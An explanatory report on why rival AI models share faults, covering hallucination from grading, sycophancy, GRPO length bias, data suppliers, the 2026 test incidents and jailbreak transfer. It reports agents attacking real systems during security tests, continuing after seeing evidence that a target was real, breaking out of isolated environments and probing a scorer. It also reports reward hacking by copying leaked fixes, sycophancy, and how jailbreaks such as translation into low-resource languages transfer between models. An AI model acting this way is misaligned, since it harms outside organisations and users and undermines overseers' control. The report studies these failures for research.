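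But the table also shows that Claude declined to answer a third of the questions without any prompting, while Gemini declined almost none. Anthropic and Google face the same public benchmarks, so right-or-wrong grading doesn't force every developer into the same habit.

The researchers then told the models how many points they would get for declining. All four declined more often as the reward rose. But at the rewards equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, they still guessed so often that each would have scored higher by declining every question.

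*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models responded less to the stakes. Ten models from Google, OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were given exam questions with stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, answering makes sense only if a model is more than 99 per cent confident. The models still answered almost everything, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

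On the hardest exam, the researchers also decided for each model whether to answer, based on its stated confidence. This reduced losses for all ten models. On a scale where answering nothing scores 0 and getting everything wrong scores close to −1, GPT-5-nano improved from −0.69 to almost 0. Gemini 3 Flash improved only from −0.52 to −0.17, because its stated confidence averaged 89 per cent and it was often wrong. So models have some useful information about their own uncertainty, but not always enough to avoid bad guesses.

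The two studies used different models and questions, which may be why only one found a clear response. Their different wording seems a less likely reason, because Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small test that used penalties instead of rewards. Both studies found that models answer too often when the stakes of an error are high.

Models decline some other questions much more often. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models classified invented species of microbe and could reply "NA" if they didn't know one. GPT-5-nano gave a false answer only 0.5 per cent of the time, while the small Llama-3.2-3B did so 92 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano had lost heavily on exam questions, so its caution here fits the idea that models guess most when a question looks like a benchmark. But models may also find it easier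 to recognise that an invented name is unfamiliar than that a hard question is too hard for them.

### Whether the reward causes the habit

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the argument that grading causes hallucination. They say a transformer must produce a continuation and can't detect when it lacks the facts, so it fills the gap with plausible text whatever the reward. If they are right, hallucination is common to these models because of their design, and changing the benchmarks won't eliminate it.

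However, "I don't know" is also a continuation that a model can learn to produce. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept this but doubt that a model can detect when to use it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives some reason to think it can. In that study, GPT-4o declined to answer more often when its token probabilities indicated low confidence, which also predicted wrong answers.

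Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence comes from tests of an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks unsupported answers. The program prevented all false answers in the tests. This is a good argument for adding such a check where a suitable database exists, but it doesn't show that a different reward couldn't reduce guessing.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether reward hacking explains invented citations. The study compared 12 open models at different stages of training, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations was 4.8 per cent before post-training and 56.7 per cent after. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models.

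To see how a careless grader might contribute to fake citations, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no data on whether the citations existed. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86 per cent of the time because they contained more citations. Human raters who don't look up references could reward fake ones in the same way.

However, the study's main preregistered prediction, that invention would increase most where it was most tempting, failed. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, so a request for sources may lead them to produce something that looks like a source even if training never rewarded faking. Naboulsi concludes that proving reward is the cause would require changing it during training.

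### Raters who prefer agreement

Human judgements can push separate models towards the same fault in much the same way. Companies often train a reward model to predict which of two answers raters will prefer. In the usual formula, each answer gets a reward r, and:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally good except that A agrees with the user's opinion, and raters choose A 60 per cent of the time. The reward model then scores A higher than B by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The developer trains the chatbot to earn a high reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving A rather than B by exp(0.41 / β).

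A chatbot that started out equally likely to give either answer would give A 60 per cent of the time with β at 1, but 98 per cent with β at 0.1. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model. If people in general like agreement, two companies could end up with equally flattering chatbots without sharing any raters or training text.

Researchers call this tendency to flatter sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that raters in a public set of preference judgements from Anthropic were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. All five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, showed sycophancy. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists the raters' preference as one source of hallucination, citing Sharma and colleagues. But they also found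 some sycophancy before the reinforcement learning stage, so models may learn part of it from ordinary human text.

Later measurements show similar behaviour across companies. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues challenged answers by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on maths and medicine. The models changed their answers in 58 per cent of cases overall, and each model's rate was between 56 and 63 per cent. Three-quarters of the changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, so the overall rate overstates the common weakness. The models abandoned a correct answer in only about 15 per cent of cases.

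Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that the 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, *Science*, 2026). Participants also rated flattering answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the flattering model again. Training on users' ratings would therefore push different companies' models towards flattery in a similar way, even if each company used only its own users' ratings. Companies may also use the same labelling firms, so some of their raters could be the same people.

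In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update included other changes, so the effect of the new reward can't be isolated.

### Answers narrower than the training data

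In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) define generative monoculture as model answers varying less than human writing does. If models only reproduced their training text, the two should vary about equally. To measure the difference, the paper compares the spread of an attribute, such as how positive a book review is, in human and generated text.

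One study compared ten human reviews from Goodreads with reviews by five models for each of 742 books. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), the books' average human scores spanned the whole range. Averages for Meta's Llama-2-chat were mostly above 0.85, even for books that people disliked. Raising the randomness of the output or asking the model to write as a particular person did not solve the problem.

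Wu and colleagues also compared solutions to 100 easy programming problems. GPT-4's correct solutions used a narrower range of algorithms than people's correct solutions. The models' code tended to be more efficient, so some of the narrowing was an improvement. But if programmers everywhere receive the same solution, a security flaw in it will appear in many companies' software.

The researchers suspect that post-training based on human preferences is a major cause of each model's narrow range of answers. This would make sense for reviews, since raters may prefer a cheerful answer to a harsh one, and training text that includes both can't easily explain why the model writes only cheerful ones. The explanation is uncertain, because the researchers had to guess that the models had trained on Goodreads reviews. The narrow range is also a common weakness only if the models narrow towards the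 same answers.

### Faults that common tests don't cover

The version of GPT-4o that flattered users had passed OpenAI's tests before release. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of those tests tracked sycophancy, and users in early trials seemed to like the model. Several rivals could miss the same fault if they relied on similar tests and user ratings.

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that most hallucination benchmarks concentrate on widely used languages, especially English, so a model may do well on them and fail badly in other languages. Safety training has had the same problem. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several such languages for each request, they got GPT-4 to comply with 79 per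 cent of them. This was one model from 2023, so the figure does not show how current rivals behave. But a company that tested refusals only in English would not have found the weakness.

Fixed lists of attacks, such as the jailbreak templates that Chang and colleagues used, also miss some weaknesses. If several companies train their models to resist those templates, all the models may score well while remaining vulnerable to a new one.

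A bad scoring rule can create a weakness, whereas a missing test only removes a reason to fix one that has another cause, such as a shortage of Zulu text. Adding the test may still help every developer.

### Separating a shared target from shared data

Researchers could test whether a shared target causes a fault by varying the target and the data separately. They could pretrain models on two collections of text with as little overlap as possible, then train separate copies of each under two different rewards. One reward would give no credit for "I don't know", and the other would penalise wrong answers. If models trained with the first reward guessed more often, whichever text they had learned from, the target would be the cause. If guessing depended mainly on the text, the data would be the cause. Several runs of each combination would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

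Existing experiments cover part of this design. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared rewards for stating confidence accurately. Under some of them, a model could earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with low confidence than by trying to be right. Models generally abstained less often under rewards that didn't allow this. Rewards can therefore create habits in a model, including unwanted ones.

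Wanted habits are harder to train than unwanted ones. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train a model to follow whatever confidence threshold the user set. The model did not learn to behave differently at different thresholds.

To test whether raters contribute to flattery, a developer could show all of them the same pairs of answers but hide the user's opinion from half of them, then train one model on each half's ratings. If the model trained on the blind ratings flattered users less, the raters' preference for answers that agree with the user would be at least part of the cause. Repeating the test with models from several companies would show whether the same preference was affecting all of them.

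Outsiders could also look for evidence that scoring affects guessing when a popular benchmark starts to penalise wrong answers. If models from several companies then guessed less on unrelated tests, and models from companies that ignored the benchmark didn't, the change in scoring would be a plausible cause. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because the companies might have improved their models for other reasons at the same time.

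## Staff, published recipes and common suppliers

Rival companies also rely on the same people and papers to learn how to build models. An engineer who changes employers may remember which training method worked, which settings to start from, how strict a quality filter should be, and which risks seemed worth testing. Anyone can learn the same things from a published paper.

None of this transfers text or weights, so it doesn't pass on false dates or backdoors. A company that adopts a method applies it to its own data and gets only the weaknesses the method itself produces. For example, if an engineer rewrote C4's rule against obscene words from memory at a new company, the rule would probably remove too much text about minorities there too, even if the company's data shared no pages with C4.

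Beliefs about risk can have a similar effect. If a safety team has only tested refusals in English, its former members may not think to test them in Zulu in their next job. But staff can also bring warnings, since people who have used a method often know its faults best.

It isn't clear how much any of this matters. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, even sharing a whole data recipe did little to make models' jailbreak failures more similar, and a remembered filter setting is a small part of a recipe. Post-training choices, which the experiment kept the same for every model, could matter more.

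### Where the researchers went

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI's former technology chief later founded Thinking Machines. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, and that DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three colleagues left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop.

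Methods are most likely to spread when researchers leave one company to start another, because founders choose all of the new company's methods at once. But founders may leave because they want to work differently. Nolan writes that some researchers saw DeepMind's focus on its Gemini models as displacing the open-ended science it used to do, and people who leave for that reason may not want to copy DeepMind's methods.

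In a hiring study published in May 2025, the investment firm SignalFire (2025) found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 (reported in Fortune, 2025). Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) gives the study's retention rates after two years: 80 per cent at Anthropic, 78 at DeepMind, 67 at OpenAI and 64 at Meta. That summer, Meta tried to recruit from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple for its new Superintelligence Labs, and OODA Loop reports that Mark Zuckerberg often made the offers himself.

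The most recent figures, which Nolan obtained from the company Zeki Data, cover researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026. Of these, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

These figures show where people went, but not what they knew or whether their new employers used it. A ratio of eight to one could mean eight people or 800. A retention rate of 67 per cent means a third of recruits left within two years, but they may have gone to universities or retired. Zeki's data cover 20,900 people at 10 companies but exclude managers, who make many of the decisions about methods. Only 19.2 per cent of DeepMind's leavers specialised in language models or models that also handle images and sound. If that share also holds for those who joined Anthropic, only about five in every 100 DeepMind leavers both specialised in these models and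 went to Anthropic.

Five people could still be enough, because a single researcher may know how an entire training run works. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Google's Gemini, moved to OpenAI in June 2026. He may have brought unpublished knowledge, but his move can't explain what the two companies already had in common. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and OpenAI had been building transformers since 2018 without employing him.

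Courts can make companies hand over documents, so lawsuits could be more informative. Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

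She dismissed an amended version on 15 June and did not let xAI amend it again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she reasoned that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Sarah Tishler, a litigator whose comments the law firm Beck Reed Riden republished, explained that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets, not just that it hired people who may have taken them.

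The judge therefore didn't decide whether any of xAI's methods reached OpenAI. A method can also move legally, as part of an engineer's general experience. When staff move between rivals, a weakness could have moved with them, but the move alone doesn't show that it did. Stronger evidence would be an unusual fault that appeared in one company's models and then in another's soon after a team moved from the first company to the second.

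### Learning from human preferences

Published methods are easier to trace than staff movements. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the agent that controlled the robot or played the game.

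In 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each described a chatbot or assistant trained in roughly this way, and Meta used the method for Llama 2 in 2023. Some of the paper's authors also changed employers. Dario Amodei left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, and Jan Leike went from DeepMind to OpenAI and later to Anthropic. Meta employed none of the six authors, so a developer could evidently adopt the method from the publications alone.

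Overconfidence is a known weakness of the method, as is the flattery that raters can encourage. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70 per cent. According to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, post-training increased the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on a set of exam questions from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

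We would expect this from the method's mathematics, because training can turn a small difference in reward into a strong preference. Suppose a model gives answer A 70 per cent probability and answer B 30 per cent, which match their true chances of being right. If A's reward is higher by 0.2 and the penalty strength β is 0.1, ideal training raises A's probability to about 95 per cent, making the model much more confident although it has learned nothing new about the question.

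Anthropic used the same method, and its researchers reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that a model trained on human preferences also looked poorly calibrated. They could largely correct this by adjusting how sharply the model favoured its top answers.

It is harder to say whether they inherited the fault from the 2017 paper. Training a model to maximise a reward could make it overconfident in this way, even at a company that had invented the procedure independently. A fair comparison would need a frontier developer that had never used rewards, and there is none.

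### GRPO and its bias towards long wrong answers

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, in its February 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, and used it to train R1, which made the method famous in January 2025. Alibaba used GRPO for Qwen3, and Mistral and the Allen Institute used modified versions for Magistral and Olmo 3. The main alternative, PPO, usually needs a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts:

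advantage of attempt i = (reward of i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose two of eight attempts pass, earning a reward of 1, and six fail, earning 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison, as Barber and Denain explain in an article for the research group Epoch AI.

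DeepSeek's original formula also divided each attempt's contribution by its length in tokens. A failed attempt of 5,000 tokens then gets the same total penalty as one of 500, so each of its tokens is penalised only a tenth as much. This weakens the pressure against long, rambling wrong answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues identified the problem in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). They found that wrong answers grew longer during training with the original formula, and that removing the division largely stopped this.

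Several developers that adopted GRPO did not reproduce the fault. ByteDance researchers changed the averaging in a variant they published in March 2025, and Mistral and the Allen Institute also corrected for length. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little about their training for outsiders to know whether they use GRPO.

The bias predates DeepSeek's paper. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in several popular open-source programs for PPO, so a developer could have picked it up from a default setting in shared software without reading about GRPO.

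The repairs spread quickly because the formula was public and the fault was easy to measure. Companies now publish less. Nolan notes that in 2025 DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. If a method spreads only through staff, the few companies that use it may all keep a fault that outside researchers would have found.

### Suppliers of labels and practice tasks

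Companies can also hire the same people and buy the same training material. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as customers, though OpenAI doesn't name its vendors in its EU summary. A lawyer who wrote example answers for two of these companies could make the same legal mistake for both. There is no public record of this happening, and a company's own checks might catch the mistake.

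Several companies may also train on the same practice tasks. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people who build or use reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated websites, spreadsheets and code projects in which models practise. Vendors sell tasks either to one customer or to several, and two founders said exclusive deals cost four to five times as much.

A faulty grader could teach the same bad habit to every buyer's model. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might find the fix in a later version of the project's code. If the grader checks only that the program works, copying the fix earns full marks. After enough tasks like this, the buyers' models might all learn to look for leaked answers instead of solving problems.

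This kind of cheating was the main quality concern for the people Barber and Denain spoke to, and one complained of many "useless bad environments". But none of them named an environment that had given two companies' models the same habit. Buyers can test tasks before using them, and one founder said companies had recently moved substantially more of the work in-house.

The best-documented fault at a data supplier was a breach of confidentiality. In March 2026, hackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor, the data supplier, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the stolen material may have included clients' rules for selecting and labelling data. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated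 but continued its projects.

OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions over the exposure of contractors' information. The breach at this one supplier worried several rival developers at once, but there is no evidence that it introduced a weakness into any model. If competitors had read and copied the stolen rules, their methods might have become more alike, but nobody has shown that this happened.

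Methods could also spread through a supplier's owner. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all paid firms like the labelling company Scale. It suggests that Meta's 2025 deal with Scale might make other customers worry that Scale would give Meta their post-training methods, but it doesn't report that this happened.

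### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from four rival companies entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. The same firm, an Israeli startup called Irregular, ran the tests for all four, so these incidents may not show a common weakness in the models. However, other incidents did not involve Irregular.

| Models from | Who ran the test | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
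| OpenAI (the attack on Hugging Face) | OpenAI | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Irregular | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular | 4 August |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular | Early August |
| Google | Irregular | 18 September |

Irregular had about 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. In a typical test, Irregular tells a model that it is in a safe, isolated environment and instructs it to attack a fictional target. This time the models could reach the real internet. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the connection open although Claude had been told there was none (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). OpenAI also described a configuration error in a post that Willison (2026) quotes.

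Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, whose fictional company turned out to have the same name as a real website. Models from several customers attacked the real site by mistake. Irregular argues that little can be learned about any particular model from the incident, because the site was poorly protected and most frontier models could have got in. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed that the Google case was part of the same issue. Constantin concludes that the events were more a problem of managing a supplier than of four separate companies losing control of their models.

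The shared supplier convincingly explains why four companies had similar incidents in the same year, but this isn't inheritance. Irregular was testing the models, not training them, so it put them in the same situation without giving them the same habits. A broken benchmark can make models look alike in the same way.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations. Only four of the six involved the company with the matching name, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), so the mistaken name doesn't explain them all. The article also cites Alan Woodward, a computer scientist who accused Irregular of wording its report so that several compromises sounded like one. The incidents may all have depended on the open connection, but the models did not all make the same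 mistake afterwards.

The open connection also does not explain why the models kept going. According to Anthropic, in all four runs against the company with the matching name, Claude eventually came across evidence that the company was real. In two of them, Claude reasoned that the company must still be part of the test. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepted that his firm had made an error but said the models then made things worse by acting in unexpected ways.

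These four runs can't show how often models ignore such evidence, because the review looked for runs in which Claude had entered a real system. A run in which it noticed the evidence early and stopped wouldn't have counted as an incident. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but that figure doesn't measure how often models ignore the evidence either, since most runs never came near a real target.

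The incidents elsewhere are better evidence that the models have something in common besides Irregular. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute said that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in the institute's own tests. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation carried out the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them as having broken out of an isolated environment; nobody had left internet access open for them.

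METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, examined the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. This fits the idea that similar training pressure is partly responsible. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, often in simulated companies where every system is fake and continuing is always safe. A model trained this way may get little practice at recognising a real system, or at stopping when it does. Companies could each produce this habit without sharing suppliers or staff.

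The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Nobody has compared otherwise identical models trained with and without that pressure. OpenAI (2026) attributed the incidents in outside tests to both the test settings and the models' advancing capabilities, so older models might have had the same habit but lacked the skill to do harm. Some of these tests also use models with lowered safeguards, which may behave differently from the public versions. Breaking out of an isolated environment is different from mistaking a real website for a fictional one, so the Hugging Face attack and the Irregular incidents may not reflect the same weakness.

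Researchers could separate the tester's mistake from the models' habits by repeating the scenario in a sealed copy, with signs that the target is real. They would tell the models in half the runs that internet access was unavailable, and in the other half that it might be available. If the models stopped only when told they might be online, the false briefing would be the main cause. If models from all four companies carried on either way, they would more likely share a habit from training. To find out whether the models had inherited it, researchers would need to know which practice environments the companies had bought from the same vendors, and the companies don't publish that.

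## Weaknesses that arise without a shared source

Convergence, in which models learn the same pattern independently, is the main rival to explanations based on shared text, teachers, tests or staff. A pattern that helps one model make predictions will usually help another, and if it sometimes misleads, it will mislead both on the same inputs. Agents that carry on when they should stop may be an example of convergence.

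### Patterns that predict well but break easily

This explanation is best developed for image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a classifier mislabels it. Classifiers that the picture wasn't designed for often mislabel it too. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the right label but that a tiny change to the picture can reverse.

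Suppose a classifier separates cats (y = 1) from dogs (y = −1), and f(x) measures some pattern in picture x. The pattern is useful if the first of these averages is above zero, and robust if the second is too:

usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robustness = average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) over all small changes δ

Suppose y × f(x) averages 0.3 on ordinary photographs, but a small change to a photograph can always lower it by 0.5. The pattern is useful but fragile, because such changes can bring the average down to −0.2. Ordinary training still rewards the classifier for using the pattern, because it measures accuracy on unaltered photographs.

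To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a classifier mislabelled them, for example by calling a dog a cat. They then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, but the new classifier did much better than chance on ordinary photographs. The faint patterns added to a dog picture labelled "cat" must therefore have carried real information about cats.

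*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) summarises the conclusion that different models tend to learn similar fragile features, which exposes them to the same attacks. It also mentions other explanations, such as the complexity of the models and how similarly their errors respond to small changes in the input. None of these explanations requires the models to have a common source.

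The mistake with the small apples may come from a language model's version of a fragile pattern. Using every number works on ordinary school problems but fails when one number is irrelevant.

But a fragile pattern can also come from a particular dataset. If the cat pictures in one public collection all came from a website that adds a watermark, the watermark would predict the label in training, and only classifiers trained on that collection would learn to rely on it. They would inherit the weakness from the collection. Grass can predict the label "cow" in the same way, but almost any team's photographs might teach a classifier that association, so classifiers trained on separate datasets could converge on it.

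### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a broader claim about internal representations, the vectors that a model computes from its input. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that these representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even across models trained with different objectives, data and media. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we see is the shadow of a deeper reality. Photographs of dogs and sentences about dogs both depend on what dogs are like, so a model that gets good enough at predicting either should learn much the same things about dogs.

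Two models' vectors may differ in length, and their entries don't correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. For each input in a large set, they found the k other inputs with the closest vectors, separately in each model. The similarity of two models can then be calculated as:

similarity = (neighbour links found in both models) / (neighbour links found in either model)

A high similarity score doesn't show why two models are alike. Huh and colleagues use "converging" to mean becoming more similar for any reason, and two models trained on the same web pages could become similar through inheritance. A match between a model trained only on pictures and one trained only on text would be better evidence that models arrive at the same representation independently.

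Models that represent ordinary inputs similarly may still fail in different ways. Two models could group thousands of everyday requests in the same way but respond differently to a jailbreak, which is an unusual input by design. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested how closely representations, training data and failures are connected.

### Similar representations and shared jailbreaks

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion weights. They gave each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts and collected ten answers to each. A judge model scored how harmful and helpful the answers were. They separately measured how similar the models' representations were, using 10,000 harmless prompts and the 100 nearest neighbours of each.

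Researchers tested how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another, using 190 pairs of models in both directions, for 380 comparisons. The score was a good predictor in every pair with highly similar representations. Some pairs with dissimilar representations also shared many jailbreaks, so similar representations aren't necessary for transfer.

The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights, but only six of the 20 models were that large, and three of those were versions of Llama with 70 billion weights. Related models may have both similar representations and similar failures because they share training data or weights, and the correlation can't distinguish this from convergence. The measure also doesn't adjust for some jailbreaks working better than others on almost any model.

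Angell and colleagues then changed the similarity directly by fine-tuning three student models on answers from a teacher model in another family. The answers were all to harmless requests, and the researchers added the student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safeguards. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours to about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong against the student also became more effective, on average, against the teacher.

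This suggests that models can come to share weaknesses through harmless answers, which would be inheritance. However, the teacher's weights never changed, so its response to any given jailbreak stayed the same. On the fixed set of jailbreaks, the average rose only because different jailbreaks now counted as strong on the student. If the added refusals protected the student against weak jailbreaks, the ones that still counted as strong would be more effective against any model. Training a student on human-written answers, with the same refusals added, would have shown how much of the increase came from the teacher.

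### Attacks on text and on internal representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks that change a model's input can transfer to other models, while attacks that change its internal vectors generally don't. Two models can represent the same information in different coordinates, much as two maps of a city can agree about where everything is even if one has north at the top and the other has east. You can follow the instruction "walk to the station" with either map, but "move three centimetres to the right" would lead you to a different place on each.

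They begin with two networks that always give the same output. The first turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and calculates its output as w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. The second uses the same vectors after a rotation and adjusts its weights to compensate. An attack that changes x has exactly the same effect on both. An attack that adds a vector δ to the internal representation changes the two outputs by different amounts:

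effect on the first network = w · δ

effect on the second network = w · (Q × δ)

If the rotation Q is random, the strongest attack on the first network is equally likely to push the second network's output in the intended direction or the opposite one. The average size of its effect on the second network is about √(2 / (πH)) times its effect on the first, where H is the number of entries in the vector. With 4,096 entries, that is about 1.2 per cent.

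The experiments mostly fit the theory. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same design and data but different random seeds. Attacks on the pictures worked almost as well on new classifiers as on those they were developed for, but attacks on the internal vectors worked much less well on new classifiers. Internal attacks also mostly failed to transfer between language models, but they could transfer between models that handle both text and images when the models' representations lined up closely enough.

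Two models can therefore share a weakness to text even if their vectors aren't interchangeable. This is consistent with Huh and colleagues, because rotating all of a model's vectors changes the vectors but leaves every input with the same neighbours.

But the theory assumes that the two networks respond identically to every input, including attacks. Rival language models may agree on ordinary requests and still respond differently to a particular jailbreak. When Gupta and colleagues developed text attacks on pairs of models and tried them on 14 others, success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The attacks seemed to work better on models built on the same language model as the ones used to develop them, which suggests that the weaknesses were inherited through weights.

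### The same data, trained again

If similar data reliably led to similar weaknesses, training a model again on the same data should produce much the same failures. Chang and colleagues tested this with base models from DataDecide, a public collection that includes three training runs for each of 25 data recipes. Each run used 100 billion tokens and produced a model with a billion weights. They gave all 75 base models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, for a total of 150 models.

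They then collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it complied with each one. These rates make up the model's failure profile. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate, even two copies of one model wouldn't have perfectly correlated profiles. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation r by the reliability of the two profiles:

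corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how consistent each model's profile is when estimated from different answers. If r is 0.93 and both reliabilities are 0.945, the corrected correlation is 0.984.

| | Same training run | Same recipe, different runs | Different recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of failure profiles | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| The same, after removing the general strength of each template and request | 0.946 | 0.421 | 0.365 |
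| Compliance with the first model's most effective tenth of jailbreaks, relative to that model | 99% | 93% | 92% |
| Chance that a jailbreak that is reliable on one model is reliable on the other | 75% | 61% | 59% |

A jailbreak counts as reliable here if the model complies at least nine times in ten. The second row covers only the 1,212 prompts that combine a known template with a known request.

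In all 25 recipes, changing the training run made more difference than changing the recipe. The best jailbreak template stayed the same in 67 per cent of pairs from the same run, but in only 27 per cent of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. Many of the differences between models therefore come from chance events in training rather than from inheritance or convergence.

Those chance events include more than the random seed, which sets a run's starting weights and the order of its data. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with its original seed, the weights began to differ after the first step because the processors don't always carry out arithmetic in the same order. The failure profiles of models from the three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly higher than the 0.814 for runs of the same recipe with different seeds.

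Attackers can still benefit from what the models have in common. On average, a jailbreak had about a 22 per cent chance of being reliable on a given model, but a 59 per cent chance if it was reliable on a model from a different recipe. A model can therefore have many quirks of its own and still share most of its strongest jailbreaks with models from other runs.

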